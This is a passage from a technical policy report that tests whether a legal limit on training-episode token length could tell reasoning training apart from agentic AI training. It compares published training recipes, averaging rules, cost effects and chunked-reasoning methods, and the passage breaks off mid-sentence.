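*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* measures cost with the third count, because companies that sell access to models usually charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. This count makes agentic episodes look much longer but barely changes the length of a reasoning response, because the model receives the prompt only once. If the text in a software-repair episode grows evenly to 131,000 tokens over 80 turns, the model processes about 65,500 tokens per turn on average, for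 a total of around 5.2 million, more than 40 times ByteDance's cap.

The extra separation comes from multiplying by the number of turns, so it is small for agents that take few turns. Even if the search agent had all 4,096 tokens in context at each of seven turns, the total would be about 28,700 tokens, well below the caps of several reasoning runs.

Measuring the text in the model's context, by contrast, can make a long agentic episode look short. *TurnCost* assumes that a model's reasoning at one turn is left out of the next request. An agent that reasons for 2,000 tokens at each of 80 turns would then write 160,000 tokens of reasoning but never have more than 2,000 of them in its context at once. A rule that mentions only "episode length" lets the developer choose the most convenient count.

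### Eight recipes and four thresholds

The table below applies four thresholds to eight training recipes, four for reasoning and four for agents. It uses the highest limit each developer set on an episode. For ALFWorld, this is the total number of tokens the model may write. For the other three agentic recipes, it is the published token limit, which includes tool output in the recipe from Golubev and colleagues.

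| Recipe | Limit (tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 130,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | | |
| Yin and colleagues, 4-billion model | 3,072 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Cascade | 40,000 | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 65,536 | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct |
| ByteDance, competition programming | 120,000 | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct |
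| **Agentic** | | | | | |
| Zhong and colleagues, web search | 4,096 | miss | miss | miss | miss |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, software | 6,000 | miss | miss | miss | miss |
| Liang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 25,600 | correct | miss | miss | miss |
| Golubev and colleagues, software | 131,000 | correct | correct | correct | miss |
| **False alarms** | | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **0 of 4** | **0 of 4** |
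| **Misses** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

At 32,000 tokens the rule misclassifies six of the eight runs, so an inspector would do better to reverse it and flag the short runs. Changing the limit instead gives three errors at best, with a limit between 3,072 and 4,096 tokens or between 120,000 and 131,000. Flagging every run, or none of them, gives four errors.

The table includes these eight recipes because their developers published usable limits and because they cover a wide range. They are not a random sample, so the counts don't estimate how often a threshold would fail across the industry. The short agentic recipes come from research on small models and simple tasks. The companies with the most capable agents publish little about their training episodes, which may be much longer. Still, a few clear examples are enough to establish that reasoning and agentic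 recipes overlap in their token limits.

### Setting the threshold very high

The best reply is to accept missing some agents and set the limit above anything that reasoning training now uses. A limit of 130,000 tokens gives no false alarms in the table. Going by Zhang's ranges, it would also catch most training on software repair and all training on desktop computers. A supporter could add that the misses matter little, because a ban on long-term planners isn't aimed at a small model trained to heat apples in a simulation. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their training should exceed the limit.

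A task with many steps can still produce a short text, however. The ALFWorld household agent takes up to 50 turns and writes at most 25,600 tokens, while the software agent in the first stage of its training had 40 turns and about 65,000 tokens. Token counts depend heavily on the length of the observations, and a page of test results uses far more tokens than "you arrive at countertop 1".

A developer could also stay just below the limit and lose little performance. Golubev and colleagues train at 130,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit by only about 1,000. If they had stopped after their first stage, at 65,000 tokens, the rule would have missed their training, and their agent would have kept most of its improvement. *SWE-Master* (2026), another recipe for software agents, first trains the model to imitate recorded runs of up to 80,000 tokens. That is also below the limit, and a check on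 reinforcement learning episodes wouldn't cover imitation anyway.

Short training episodes can also prepare a model for somewhat longer tasks. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on text games that take at least four steps to solve and tested it on larger games that take eight. When trained on the short games with reinforcement learning alone, it solved 12% of the larger games, compared with 59% for a model trained on the larger games directly. But a model that first imitated 60 solved examples of the short games, and then trained with reinforcement learning on 400 more episodes of them, also reached 59%. Imitation alone had brought it to 53%. Going from four steps to eight is a small jump, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same result when going from four steps to 400. But it weakens the assumption that an agent must train on episodes as long as its later tasks.

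Raising the limit to 500,000 tokens protects better against false alarms, but few agentic episodes would exceed it. All four agentic recipes in the table stay under the limit. According to Zhang's ranges, text games, web shopping, web browsing, most software repair and some desktop work do too.

Caps on reasoning length are already approaching the 130,000-token limit. DeepSeek's cap reached 65,536 tokens in work published in 2025, and ByteDance's reached 120,000 in 2026, only 8% below the limit. Three or four published runs are too few to establish a growth rate, but developers have an incentive to keep raising their caps for as long as longer reasoning improves accuracy.

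Two more doublings would raise a cap of 120,000 tokens to 480,000. The computation required may delay this, since the fastest-growing part would increase about 16-fold. A regulator could raise the threshold as responses grow, but would miss more agents with each increase.

A very high threshold can still help detect agentic training. At current episode lengths, an episode of more than 500,000 tokens is strong evidence of such training, which an inspector could confirm by looking at a few logs. An episode below the limit is hardly any evidence against agentic training.

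### Cap, average, percentile or maximum

A training run contains thousands or millions of episodes, so a rule also needs a way to turn their lengths into one number. The response cap is the easiest number to check, but typical responses can be much shorter. If the table used typical lengths for the reasoning recipes, an 8,000-token threshold would give two false alarms instead of three, and a 32,000-token threshold would give one.

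Using averages would lower the agentic numbers too. *WEIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) allowed 40 turns in ALFWorld, but agents trained with three different learning methods averaged 13.7, 16.9 and 17.8 turns. If every turn used the full 512 tokens that Liang and colleagues allow, those averages would be about 7,000, 8,700 and 9,100 tokens. An 8,000-token limit would then flag the second and third methods but not the first, though all three train agents to do the same chores.

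The average depends on the mix of problems as well. DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to a broad set of mathematics problems averaged about 6,100 tokens, while Zhang reports an average of about 23,000 for the same model on problems from the 2025 AIME. A developer can therefore lower the average by adding easy problems. Suppose 4% of episodes are agentic and 131,000 tokens long, and the rest are answers of 500 tokens. The average is

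$$0.04 \times 131{,}000 + 0.96 \times 500 = 5{,}720,$$

which passes even the lowest threshold in the table.

The 95th percentile, the length that 95% of episodes don't exceed, also fails to detect the agentic episodes in the same example. It is 500 tokens, because the agentic episodes are all in the longest 5%. In a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million responses, 5% would be 265,000 episodes. Wang and Ammanabrolu needed only 5,000 episodes to raise a small model's success rate in a text game from 17% to 88%.

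But when more than 5% of the responses in a reasoning run hit the token cap, the 95th percentile of response length equals the cap. In Nvidia's first mathematics stage, about 15% of responses still hit the 24,000-token cap after 100 training steps, so the 95th percentile stayed at 24,000 tokens, well above the average.

The maximum would catch the hidden agentic episodes, but it is extremely sensitive to rare accidents. If each response independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does so in a run of 5.3 million is

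$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{5{,}300{,}000} \approx 99.5\%.$$

A model that occasionally gets stuck repeating itself would trigger the rule. Capping episode length below the threshold prevents this, but then the inspector only needs to check the cap.

### When one run crosses the limit

Developers often raise their token limits during training, so a run can change category while the work stays the same. With a threshold of 50,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have counted as a reasoning run for its first 8,200 steps and as an agentic run for its last 2,200, though it never had tools. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models would have crossed a threshold of 32,000 when their limit rose from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens.

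The software agent of Golubev and colleagues would have crossed a 130,000-token limit between its two training stages, although it was an agent from the start and repaired bugs with the same tools in both. The developers drew the problems for both stages from the same collection. They made the second stage harder by removing problems that the model solved more than about two thirds of the time, and they also removed those it had never solved.

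A rule could classify the whole training run by its highest cap and require the developer to declare that cap in advance. Developers could respond by registering each stage as a separate run. Small changes in software also affect episode length, even when developers aren't trying to avoid the rule. In *TurnCost*, one model typically took 97 turns on one scaffold and 134 on the other. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), removing the planning component cut a 30-billion-parameter model's median run from around 40 turns to 5, mostly because the model gave up without editing anything. The same change lengthened a 550-billion-parameter model's median run from 74 turns to 108.

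### Elapsed time

Measuring episodes in minutes would avoid the argument over which tokens to count. It also seems closer to the worry about agents that pursue goals over long periods. But the time an episode takes is roughly

$$t = \frac{N}{v} + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $v$ its writing speed in tokens per second, and $w_k$ the wait for the $k$-th tool call. A reasoning episode has only the first term.

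At 50 tokens per second, a model takes about 33 minutes to write a 100,000-token solution to a mathematics problem. At the same speed, a software agent that writes 6,000 tokens and makes 40 tool calls takes under three minutes if each call returns in a second, and 42 minutes if each call runs a minute-long set of tests. The agent can therefore take far less time than the mathematics or somewhat more, depending on how long its tool calls run. On hardware that writes three times as fast, the mathematics takes only 11 minutes. Writing speed also depends on how many responses the chips are producing at once, which is unrelated to the task.

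Waiting times also vary for reasons unrelated to whether an episode is agentic. Zhang notes that preparing a fresh environment for an agent, such as a browser session or a copy of a software project, can take seconds to minutes, and that outside services may time out or limit how often the agent can call them. The same episode would look more agentic on a slow website than on a fast local copy of that site. Developers already have a commercial reason to cut these delays, because expensive chips may sit idle during them.

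The pauses give some information, since a model that works without tools never has to wait for one. But to separate tool pauses from ordinary delays, an inspector has to identify the tool calls first, and after that the timing adds very little.

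## What a token limit would cost mathematics and coding training

Under a legal limit on response length, developers could still train models on mathematics and coding, but the models could write only a limited amount of working on each problem. How much this would hinder training depends on how much working the models need. Published experiments suggest that developers can greatly shorten the working of models that already reason well, but most of those models first learned from long responses. A limit of 8,000 tokens would therefore probably hinder training far more than one of 32,000, while a limit of 100,000 would have little effect at present.

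### How a cap changes what a model learns

A response that hits the cap usually gets no reward, even if all the working so far is correct. If every response to a problem gets no reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, set a cap of 4,000 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model that had averaged about 13,000 on AIME problems. Early in training, all 16 responses got no reward on around half of the problems, mainly because every response hit the cap.

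The cap also changes which methods the model learns. Suppose a short method solves a problem 25% of the time and a long one 75% of the time, and the model uses each for eight of its 16 responses. With no cap, two short and six long responses are correct, so the average advantage is −0.5 for the short method and +0.5 for the long one. With a cap that every long response exceeds, only the two correct short responses are rewarded and the mean reward falls to 0.125. The average advantage becomes about +0.38 for the short method and −0.38 for the long one, so the update makes the less accurate method more common.

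Models can shorten their responses more than a cap requires. In one of the Nvidia runs, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the cap allowed 4,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the training becoming dominated by easy problems that the model could solve very briefly.

Developers can soften both effects. The Nemotron-Cascade team at first skipped unfinished responses instead of scoring them as failures. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) interrupted the model when it used up its reasoning allowance, inserting a sentence that says time is up and asks for a final answer. An interrupted response can still earn the reward if the model has got far enough to answer correctly. Neither technique lets the model finish a method that needs more tokens than the limit allows.

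### A 256-token budget against a 4,096-token budget

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how a token cap during training affects performance on problems unlike the training problems in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, under caps that included 128, 256 and 4,096 tokens. They used GRPO, rewarded only correct answers, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

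The training set had 900 polynomial problems. In one, the model must find the largest root of $144x^3-276x^2-104x-9$, write it in lowest terms as $n/m$, and give $|n|\cdot|m|$. The root is 9/4, so the answer is 36. The team tested each model on 100 new problems of this kind and on 100 of an unfamiliar kind, evaluating expressions with mixed arithmetic operations. Each run lasted 224 steps, and the results are averaged over three runs.

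Accuracy on the familiar problems peaked at a cap of 256 tokens and dipped slightly with higher caps, while accuracy on the unfamiliar ones kept rising up to 4,096. These scores count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is right, but scores for single attempts followed the same pattern. The pattern also held when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens at test time, so a higher cap at that stage didn't remove the disadvantage of training with a low one.

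The training records suggest that this happened because the models capped at 128 and 256 tokens learned to answer with little working. Their reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to climb just as their average response suddenly became shorter. With the 4,096-token cap, responses grew longer throughout training.

Three sample answers to $5x^3+13x^2+4x-4=0$ fit this explanation. The roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, and the task is to find the smallest and multiply the absolute values of its numerator and denominator, which gives 2. All three models answered 2. The 128-token model wrote only the answer. The 256-token model listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, two of which are wrong, and then gave −2 as the smallest. The 4,096-token model tested possible roots until it found −2, divided the polynomial by $x+2$ and solved the remaining quadratic.

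Xue and colleagues argue that many solutions can fit the training problems equally well, including shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and that working through more steps can favor general methods. They found a similar pattern in a small network that writes out no reasoning but applies the same layer repeatedly before it answers. On a puzzle about tracing symbols back through a sequence, two repetitions brought accuracy on familiar sequences close to 100%, but accuracy on a different class of sequences kept improving up to about 44 repetitions. They don't claim this always happens, since some shortcuts may persist however long the model works.

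Regulators could underestimate the damage from a token limit if they relied on the usual tests. A developer who tested the limit only on familiar problems could report no loss even though the model had become worse at unfamiliar ones.

### From hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands

The numbers in this experiment don't apply to a limit of 32,000 tokens. A budget of 256 tokens is less than a page and can't hold the full working for a typical cubic equation, whereas 32,000 tokens would be ample. But a larger cap may still do harm, as it did here, when the best general method needs more tokens than the cap allows. This could happen under a 32,000-token limit with competition problems that take tens of thousands of tokens. That is an inference from a very small model on simple problems, though studies at greater lengths give it some support.

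Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics with responses of up to about 14,000 tokens, and again with up to about 32,000. They described progress with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of training compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting level and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Longer responses made early progress slower but raised the ceiling, so the run with the higher cap fell behind at first and later overtook the other. A curve fitted to the first half of the longer run predicted the second half well. Many other design choices, including how to average over responses, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

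A short trial could therefore make a token limit look free, or even helpful, because the cost appears only after enough training.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares two versions of a much larger model. The company first trained the model with a cap of 40,000 tokens, then raised the cap to 80,000 in steps of 8,000.

| Test | 40,000-token version | 80,000-token version |
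|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1% | 86.8% |

Doubling the cap raised scores by two to three points in mathematics and competition-style programming, but barely changed them in software repair. These gains may overstate the effect of length, since the version with the higher cap also had extra training on harder problems and could reason at greater length during the tests.

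According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained the official version of that model under stricter token constraints to reduce cost and delay. A variant called Speciale, which used more reasoning tokens, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points and placed tenth at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics. A company can evidently sell a good general model that writes shorter responses, but DeepSeek's best competition results came from the variant that wrote longer ones.

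In coding, too, the benefit of a higher cap seems to depend on how hard the problem is. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey that includes some training experiments, found first-attempt success rates of about 31% to 32% with caps of 1,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 30,000 tokens. It recommends 16,000 tokens to maximise first-attempt success and 4,000 as an economical default. On olympiad programming, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) reports that three models' scores kept rising up to their maximum output length, while a fourth's levelled off after about 48,000 tokens. That study varied the token limit on models that were already trained, so it is better evidence of how much reasoning these problems need than of how a cap affects training.

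### Cutting length without losing accuracy

Other experiments suggest that much of the length in reasoning training is unnecessary. DLER, short for "Doing Length Penalty Right", uses a simple hard cap as its length penalty and changes the learning rule. Liu, Dong and colleagues dropped problems on which all 16 responses succeeded or all failed, and drew new ones until the batch was full. They also scaled advantages over the whole batch instead of over each problem, and loosened the clipping that had suppressed words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy rose on all five mathematics tests.

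Much of the reduction in length came from failed attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the average wrong response shrank by 82%, from 736 steps to 131, while the average correct response shrank by 56%, from 245 steps to 108.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget for the average response instead. With a task reward $r$, a response length $L$ and a budget $B$, the model maximises

$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right).$$

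The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the average length in a batch exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. A response within the budget incurs no penalty, so training doesn't push the model to make it shorter. The researchers also capped every response at 4,000 tokens during training.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the model on three problems at once, with 5,120 tokens for all of them. Long reasoning on the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the third, so the model learns to ration them without any explicit penalty. They then tested it on one problem at a time.

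| Method and starting model | Change in average tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DLER, DeepSeek-R1-7B | −69% | up on all five tests, by 0.2 to 4.1 points |
| DLER, Nemotron-8B | −54% | up on three tests, down on two; AIME 2024 down 2.9 points |
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B | −52% | average down 0.8 points |
| LACONIC, DeepSeek-1.5B | −71% | average down 2.1 points |
| Batched training, JustRL-1.5B | −40% to −63%, by test | up on three tests, down on two; AIME 2025 down 6.7 points |
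| Batched training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −16% to −32%, by test | up on all five tests; AIME 2025 up 13.3 points |

Some losses on hard problems were larger than the averages. With LACONIC, the two models' scores on the 2024 AIME fell by 4.0 and 5.8 points. The changes in the last two rows are less reliable than they look because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a fall of 6.7 points is two problems and a rise of 13.3 points is four.

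Newer methods have also shortened responses while raising scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 39–56% fewer tokens on four tests and scored higher on each. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on a programming test fell from 13,139 to 7,808 tokens while its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. A harsher penalty in the same study shortened responses further, to 5,477 tokens, but accuracy fell to 18.3%. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored nearly nine points lower with the harsher penalty than with the milder one.

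Accuracy may be highest at an intermediate response length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with length penalties of different strengths, all under a cap of 16,000 tokens. In many cases, in both mathematics and coding, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. One model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per response, but 19.5% without a penalty, when it used more than 12,000. Another model did about as well or slightly better without a penalty.

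In the same study, researchers sampled many answers to each problem and checked the most common one. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where individual answers became less accurate because they varied more. A developer who samples many answers and takes a vote could therefore still benefit from longer responses that don't improve the accuracy of individual answers.

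### What the shortened models had already learned

Nearly all of these methods shorten the responses of a model already trained to reason at length. The "DeepSeek" models in the table are small models trained to imitate the long responses of DeepSeek-R1. DeepScaleR-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B are versions of these models trained further with reinforcement learning, and Nemotron-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were also already reasoning models. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of such methods, lists the small DeepSeek-R1 models among the most common starting points.

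A limit on all training would also apply to the first stage. A limit of 8,000 tokens would have prevented the DeepSeek-R1 run that produced the long responses. Developers could still use public models that predate the rule, or imitate their responses if the rule covered only reinforcement learning. But they would be building on old models, and the experiments provide little evidence of how far training under a low limit could improve on them.

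The batched training also shows that a model can retain the ability to write long solutions from earlier stages. After learning to fit three problems into 5,120 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reasoned more briefly but still averaged 17,498 tokens on the 2025 AIME. The models that Xue and colleagues trained with small budgets had no such earlier stage, and allowing them more tokens at test time didn't close the gap.

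The best counterexample is Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that scored 24.7% with 6,600 tokens. It had no earlier reasoning training, so a model can improve from that starting point while its average response stays below 8,000 tokens. But individual responses could still reach 16,000 tokens, and the penalty was weakest on the hardest problems. The score is also low for a model of its size. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 70% on the 2025 AIME before any shortening, with an average of 20,773 tokens. The tests are from different years and the two models had very different training, but the comparison is no evidence that short responses alone would produce a model as strong.

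### An exemption for mathematics and coding

Exempting mathematics and coding from the limit might work for mathematics problems that a model solves in one response. It fails for coding, because the exemption would cover both programs written in one response and agents that spend dozens of turns working in a software project.

MiniMax trained its model on mathematics and coding in the same run. *MiniMax-M1* lists nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 competitive programming problems and several thousand software tasks from public GitHub projects. For the software tasks, the company built a sandbox that imitates a developer's workflow and runs the model's code against tests. The report calls the model an agent in these tasks but doesn't give a number of turns, so "coding" could mean submitting one repair or spending an hour editing, testing and revising.

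Exempting coding would also undo the main success of a high threshold. The one agentic recipe that a 130,000-token limit caught, from Golubev and colleagues, trains an agent to repair code, so it would be exempt. Developers could bring other agents under the exemption too, since booking a flight or managing files becomes a programming task if the agent does it by writing and running scripts.

The exemption would also be too narrow for reasoning training. Scores on logic puzzles improved more than scores on any other test in the MiniMax comparison above, and these puzzles are neither mathematics nor coding in the usual sense. Because developers mix subjects within a run, an inspector would have to classify each task separately and decide many borderline cases.

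An exemption by subject therefore also needs a criterion for what the model may do during an attempt. For example, the rule could exempt only attempts that consist of a single response, with no outside text after the prompt. This would exempt DeepSeek's 8,000 bug fixes but not the 80-turn repairs of Golubev and colleagues, although both are coding. The subject would then matter much less, since a single-response logic puzzle is no closer to agent training than a single-response equation.

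### Limits of 8,000, 32,000 and 100,000 tokens

The table compares three possible token limits on any training response. The second and third columns follow from the published caps, and the last column is an inference from the experiments above.

| Limit | Reasoning training it would permit | Reasoning training it would prevent | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | the shortening stages of DLER, LACONIC and batched training | DeepSeek-R1, every Nemotron-Cascade mathematics stage, both MiniMax versions | high for new reasoning models |
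| 32,000 | the 14,000-token run of Khatri and colleagues, the first two Nemotron-Cascade stages | the last Nemotron-Cascade stage, both MiniMax versions | moderate, mostly on hard problems |
| 100,000 | all of the above, and ByteDance's runs at 90,000 | ByteDance's extension to 120,000 | low at present |

An 8,000-token limit would leave room for school mathematics, many everyday programming problems and training existing models to give shorter responses. But before DLER, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to AIME competition problems averaged roughly 8,300 tokens (245 steps of about 34 tokens each), so many would have exceeded the limit. Developers would probably find it much harder to train new models to solve such problems unless they could divide the work into shorter responses. The search and software agents that train on short episodes would remain under the limit.

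Under a 32,000-token limit, developers could probably keep most of the benefits of reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1's cap is 32,768 tokens, and lowering it by 2% to meet the limit would be unlikely to matter. The losses would come on the hardest problems, the only ones where results improved when Nvidia raised its cap beyond 32,000 tokens. More efficient training might recover some of the loss, since DLER improved accuracy with a far lower cap, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

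Of the runs described so far, a limit of 100,000 tokens would affect only ByteDance's longest, in which accuracy was still rising with length at 120,000 tokens. The limit would restrict training more if developers moved on to problems that need longer solutions, such as research mathematics. Some companies may already train beyond 100,000 tokens without having published it.

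## Reasoning split into many short pieces

The cost estimates for a token limit assumed that a model works through each problem in a single response, but developers can also divide the work into shorter pieces. A model can write 98,000 tokens on one competition problem while never having more than about 8,000 tokens of its reasoning in context, and the training log may record this as one long episode or as 23 short ones. The published motive is efficiency, because the computation for a single response grows faster than the response's length.

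### Chunks of 8,000 tokens

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, describe a training method called Delethink. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state and not on the history that led to it. Delethink imposes something close to this on a model's reasoning:

1. The model receives the problem and writes up to 8,192 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of the response (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens.
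3. The model continues from there and writes up to 4,096 new tokens.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the model finishes or has used five chunks.

With chunk size $C$, carried-over text $m$ and at most $I$ chunks, the model can write

$$C + (I-1)(C-m) = 8{,}192 + 4 \times 4{,}096 = 24{,}576$$

tokens in total. A program checks the final answer, and every chunk gets the same advantage. If a chunk ends with notes that help a later chunk reach the right answer, those notes become more likely, so the model learns to leave itself what it needs.

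The researchers used Delethink to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long responses, on about 40,000 competition problems. They compared it with the same model given ordinary training on single responses of up to 24,576 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on three mathematics competitions. Ordinary training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens scored about 5.5 points lower than Delethink. The model evidently needed the extra reasoning but didn't need to keep all of it in context.

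The paper's settings list a "response length" of 8,192 tokens for Delethink and 24,576 for ordinary training. An inspector who looked up this cap in the code would therefore record a threefold difference between two runs that allow the same total amount of reasoning.

The gap widens with longer reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues kept the chunk size the same but raised the maximum number of chunks from five to 23, which allows 98,304 tokens. After 150 more training steps on harder problems, the model solved 49% of the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. They estimate that training on one Nvidia H100 chip, with solutions averaging roughly 95,000 tokens, would take seven months with Delethink and 27 months without it.

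Splitting has limits. With chunks of about 2,000 tokens, the model still improved but performed worse than the versions with larger chunks. The researchers also tested chunking on two larger models that had no Delethink training, using crosswords, where a solver must remember every word already filled in. Chunking made little difference on 7×7 grids but lowered performance on 14×14 grids.

### Summaries in place of the last few thousand tokens

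*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to stop and summarise. The model reasons for up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a summary, and the next piece starts from only the problem and that summary. A chain has at most five pieces, which all share one reward. The researchers first taught the model the format by fine-tuning it on existing solutions, which they had cut into pieces and joined with summaries from another model.

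This method started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Delethink and reached 50.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 38.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model wrote more in total (about 23,400 tokens on average, compared with 18,300), but a training step took 225 seconds instead of 300.

The number of "turns" recorded in the training logs also depends on the set-up. With a maximum of three pieces, the model settled at around two turns, and with a maximum of ten, it used five or six. Allowing longer pieces reduced the number of turns. The team trained the model with a software component called AgentLoop, so an inspector who searched the code for "agent" and "turns" would find both, even though the training was only on mathematics.

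A method from Carnegie Mellon University makes it harder to tell where an episode ends. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) have a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, summarise the result in at most 2,048, discard the reasoning and start another round from the summary. In training, each round earns a reward for its own answer, regardless of what happens in later rounds. The software also saves the summaries, and from the second pass through the data onwards, the model starts from a saved summary instead of the original problem. The longest possible chain therefore grows by three rounds with each pass. After four passes, a chain could be 12 rounds and about 192,000 tokens long, with parts written by successive versions of the model, although no single training response would exceed 16,000 tokens.

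The resulting model has 4 billion parameters. On the November 2025 HMMT, a student mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. Some of this gain came from the procedure rather than the training, since even the untrained model reached 56.7% with 192,000 tokens, compared with 66.3% for the trained one. Still, the training improved reasoning more than ten times as long as any response it rewarded. Wu and colleagues call their approach "myopic" and argue that it works as long as each round makes roughly steady progress towards the answer.

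### ByteDance's pipeline

When single responses began to require too much compute, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance switched to many rounds of shorter ones. In each round, the model writes a program for the competition problem or refines its previous one. The same model then judges the program and explains its verdict. During testing, the model gives eight verdicts, and work stops if all eight are positive. Otherwise, the software picks one of the negative verdicts at random and gives it to the model with the old program, and the model writes a new one.

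One such sequence, called a thread, can last 16 rounds, and 16 threads can work on a problem independently. The system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts. It used 7.6 million tokens per problem on average and solved about 61% of the test problems, compared with 34% for a single response of around 60,000 tokens. One thread reached about 55% with 500,000 tokens. Any of these three token counts could be given as the length of the model's reasoning.

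Those totals describe the finished system in use. For training, the team ran a chain of rounds with a single verdict in each, and rewarded every turn $t$ only for its own result:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a program passes all the tests} \\ 1 & \text{if a verdict agrees with the tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues note that this turns the problem into a "contextual bandit". In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives its reward at once, and the effect on later situations doesn't count. They also describe an alternative, which would credit a turn with later rewards as well:

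$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the model writes a program with an obvious mistake, correctly judges it wrong and then fixes it. The three rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the team's setting, the first turn's return is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, so training would favor programs whose mistakes are easy to find. So $\gamma$ determines whether the model learns to set up its own later turns, which is close to the worry about long-range planning, but these three turns would have the same length under either setting.

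Training on the whole chain also made little difference to the final result. A model that learned to write and judge programs separately, in single responses, reached about 60% in the full pipeline. A developer could therefore train only on single responses and add the rounds after training, so an inspection of the training would not find them.

### Many turns with nothing from outside

By the definition used here, the ByteDance training is reasoning training spread over many turns. Those turns, along with the alternating roles and very large totals, make it look agentic in the logs. But agentic training also involves outside observations between turns, and here there are none of substance. The model reads only the problem, its own earlier programs and verdicts, and a set of fixed instructions that are the same for every problem. The instructions for refining a program mention that a "judge"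 found fault with it, but the judge is the same model. As in ByteDance's single-response training, test results affect only the reward.

A small change would have the model act on information from outside. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing it the test cases that its program failed. This need not make the episodes any longer.

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) already does something similar with mathematics. The model gets several attempts at a problem, and after each one an outside checker adds a pass or fail to the text. In the version with two attempts, the only outside information the model gets is that its first answer was wrong. Strictly, this outside feedback makes the training agentic, although an episode may have only two turns, while the ByteDance threads can have 16 rounds.

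### "Long-horizon" tasks in about 4,000 tokens

A long-horizon task doesn't always require a long text. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) measures the horizon by how many intermediate results a model must reach before the answer. In one of the paper's tasks, the model solves a series of arithmetic puzzles and succeeds only if it gets all of them right. Each puzzle gets 512 tokens, so a series of eight fits into 4,096.

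Such tasks are hard to learn because complete successes become rare. A model that solves each puzzle 80% of the time gets eight in a row right about 17% of the time, and 32 in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Progressive point matching therefore rewards partial progress. If $\phi(s)$ is the number of intermediate results from a reference solution that the model has reached at point $s$, each segment of its work earns the increase:

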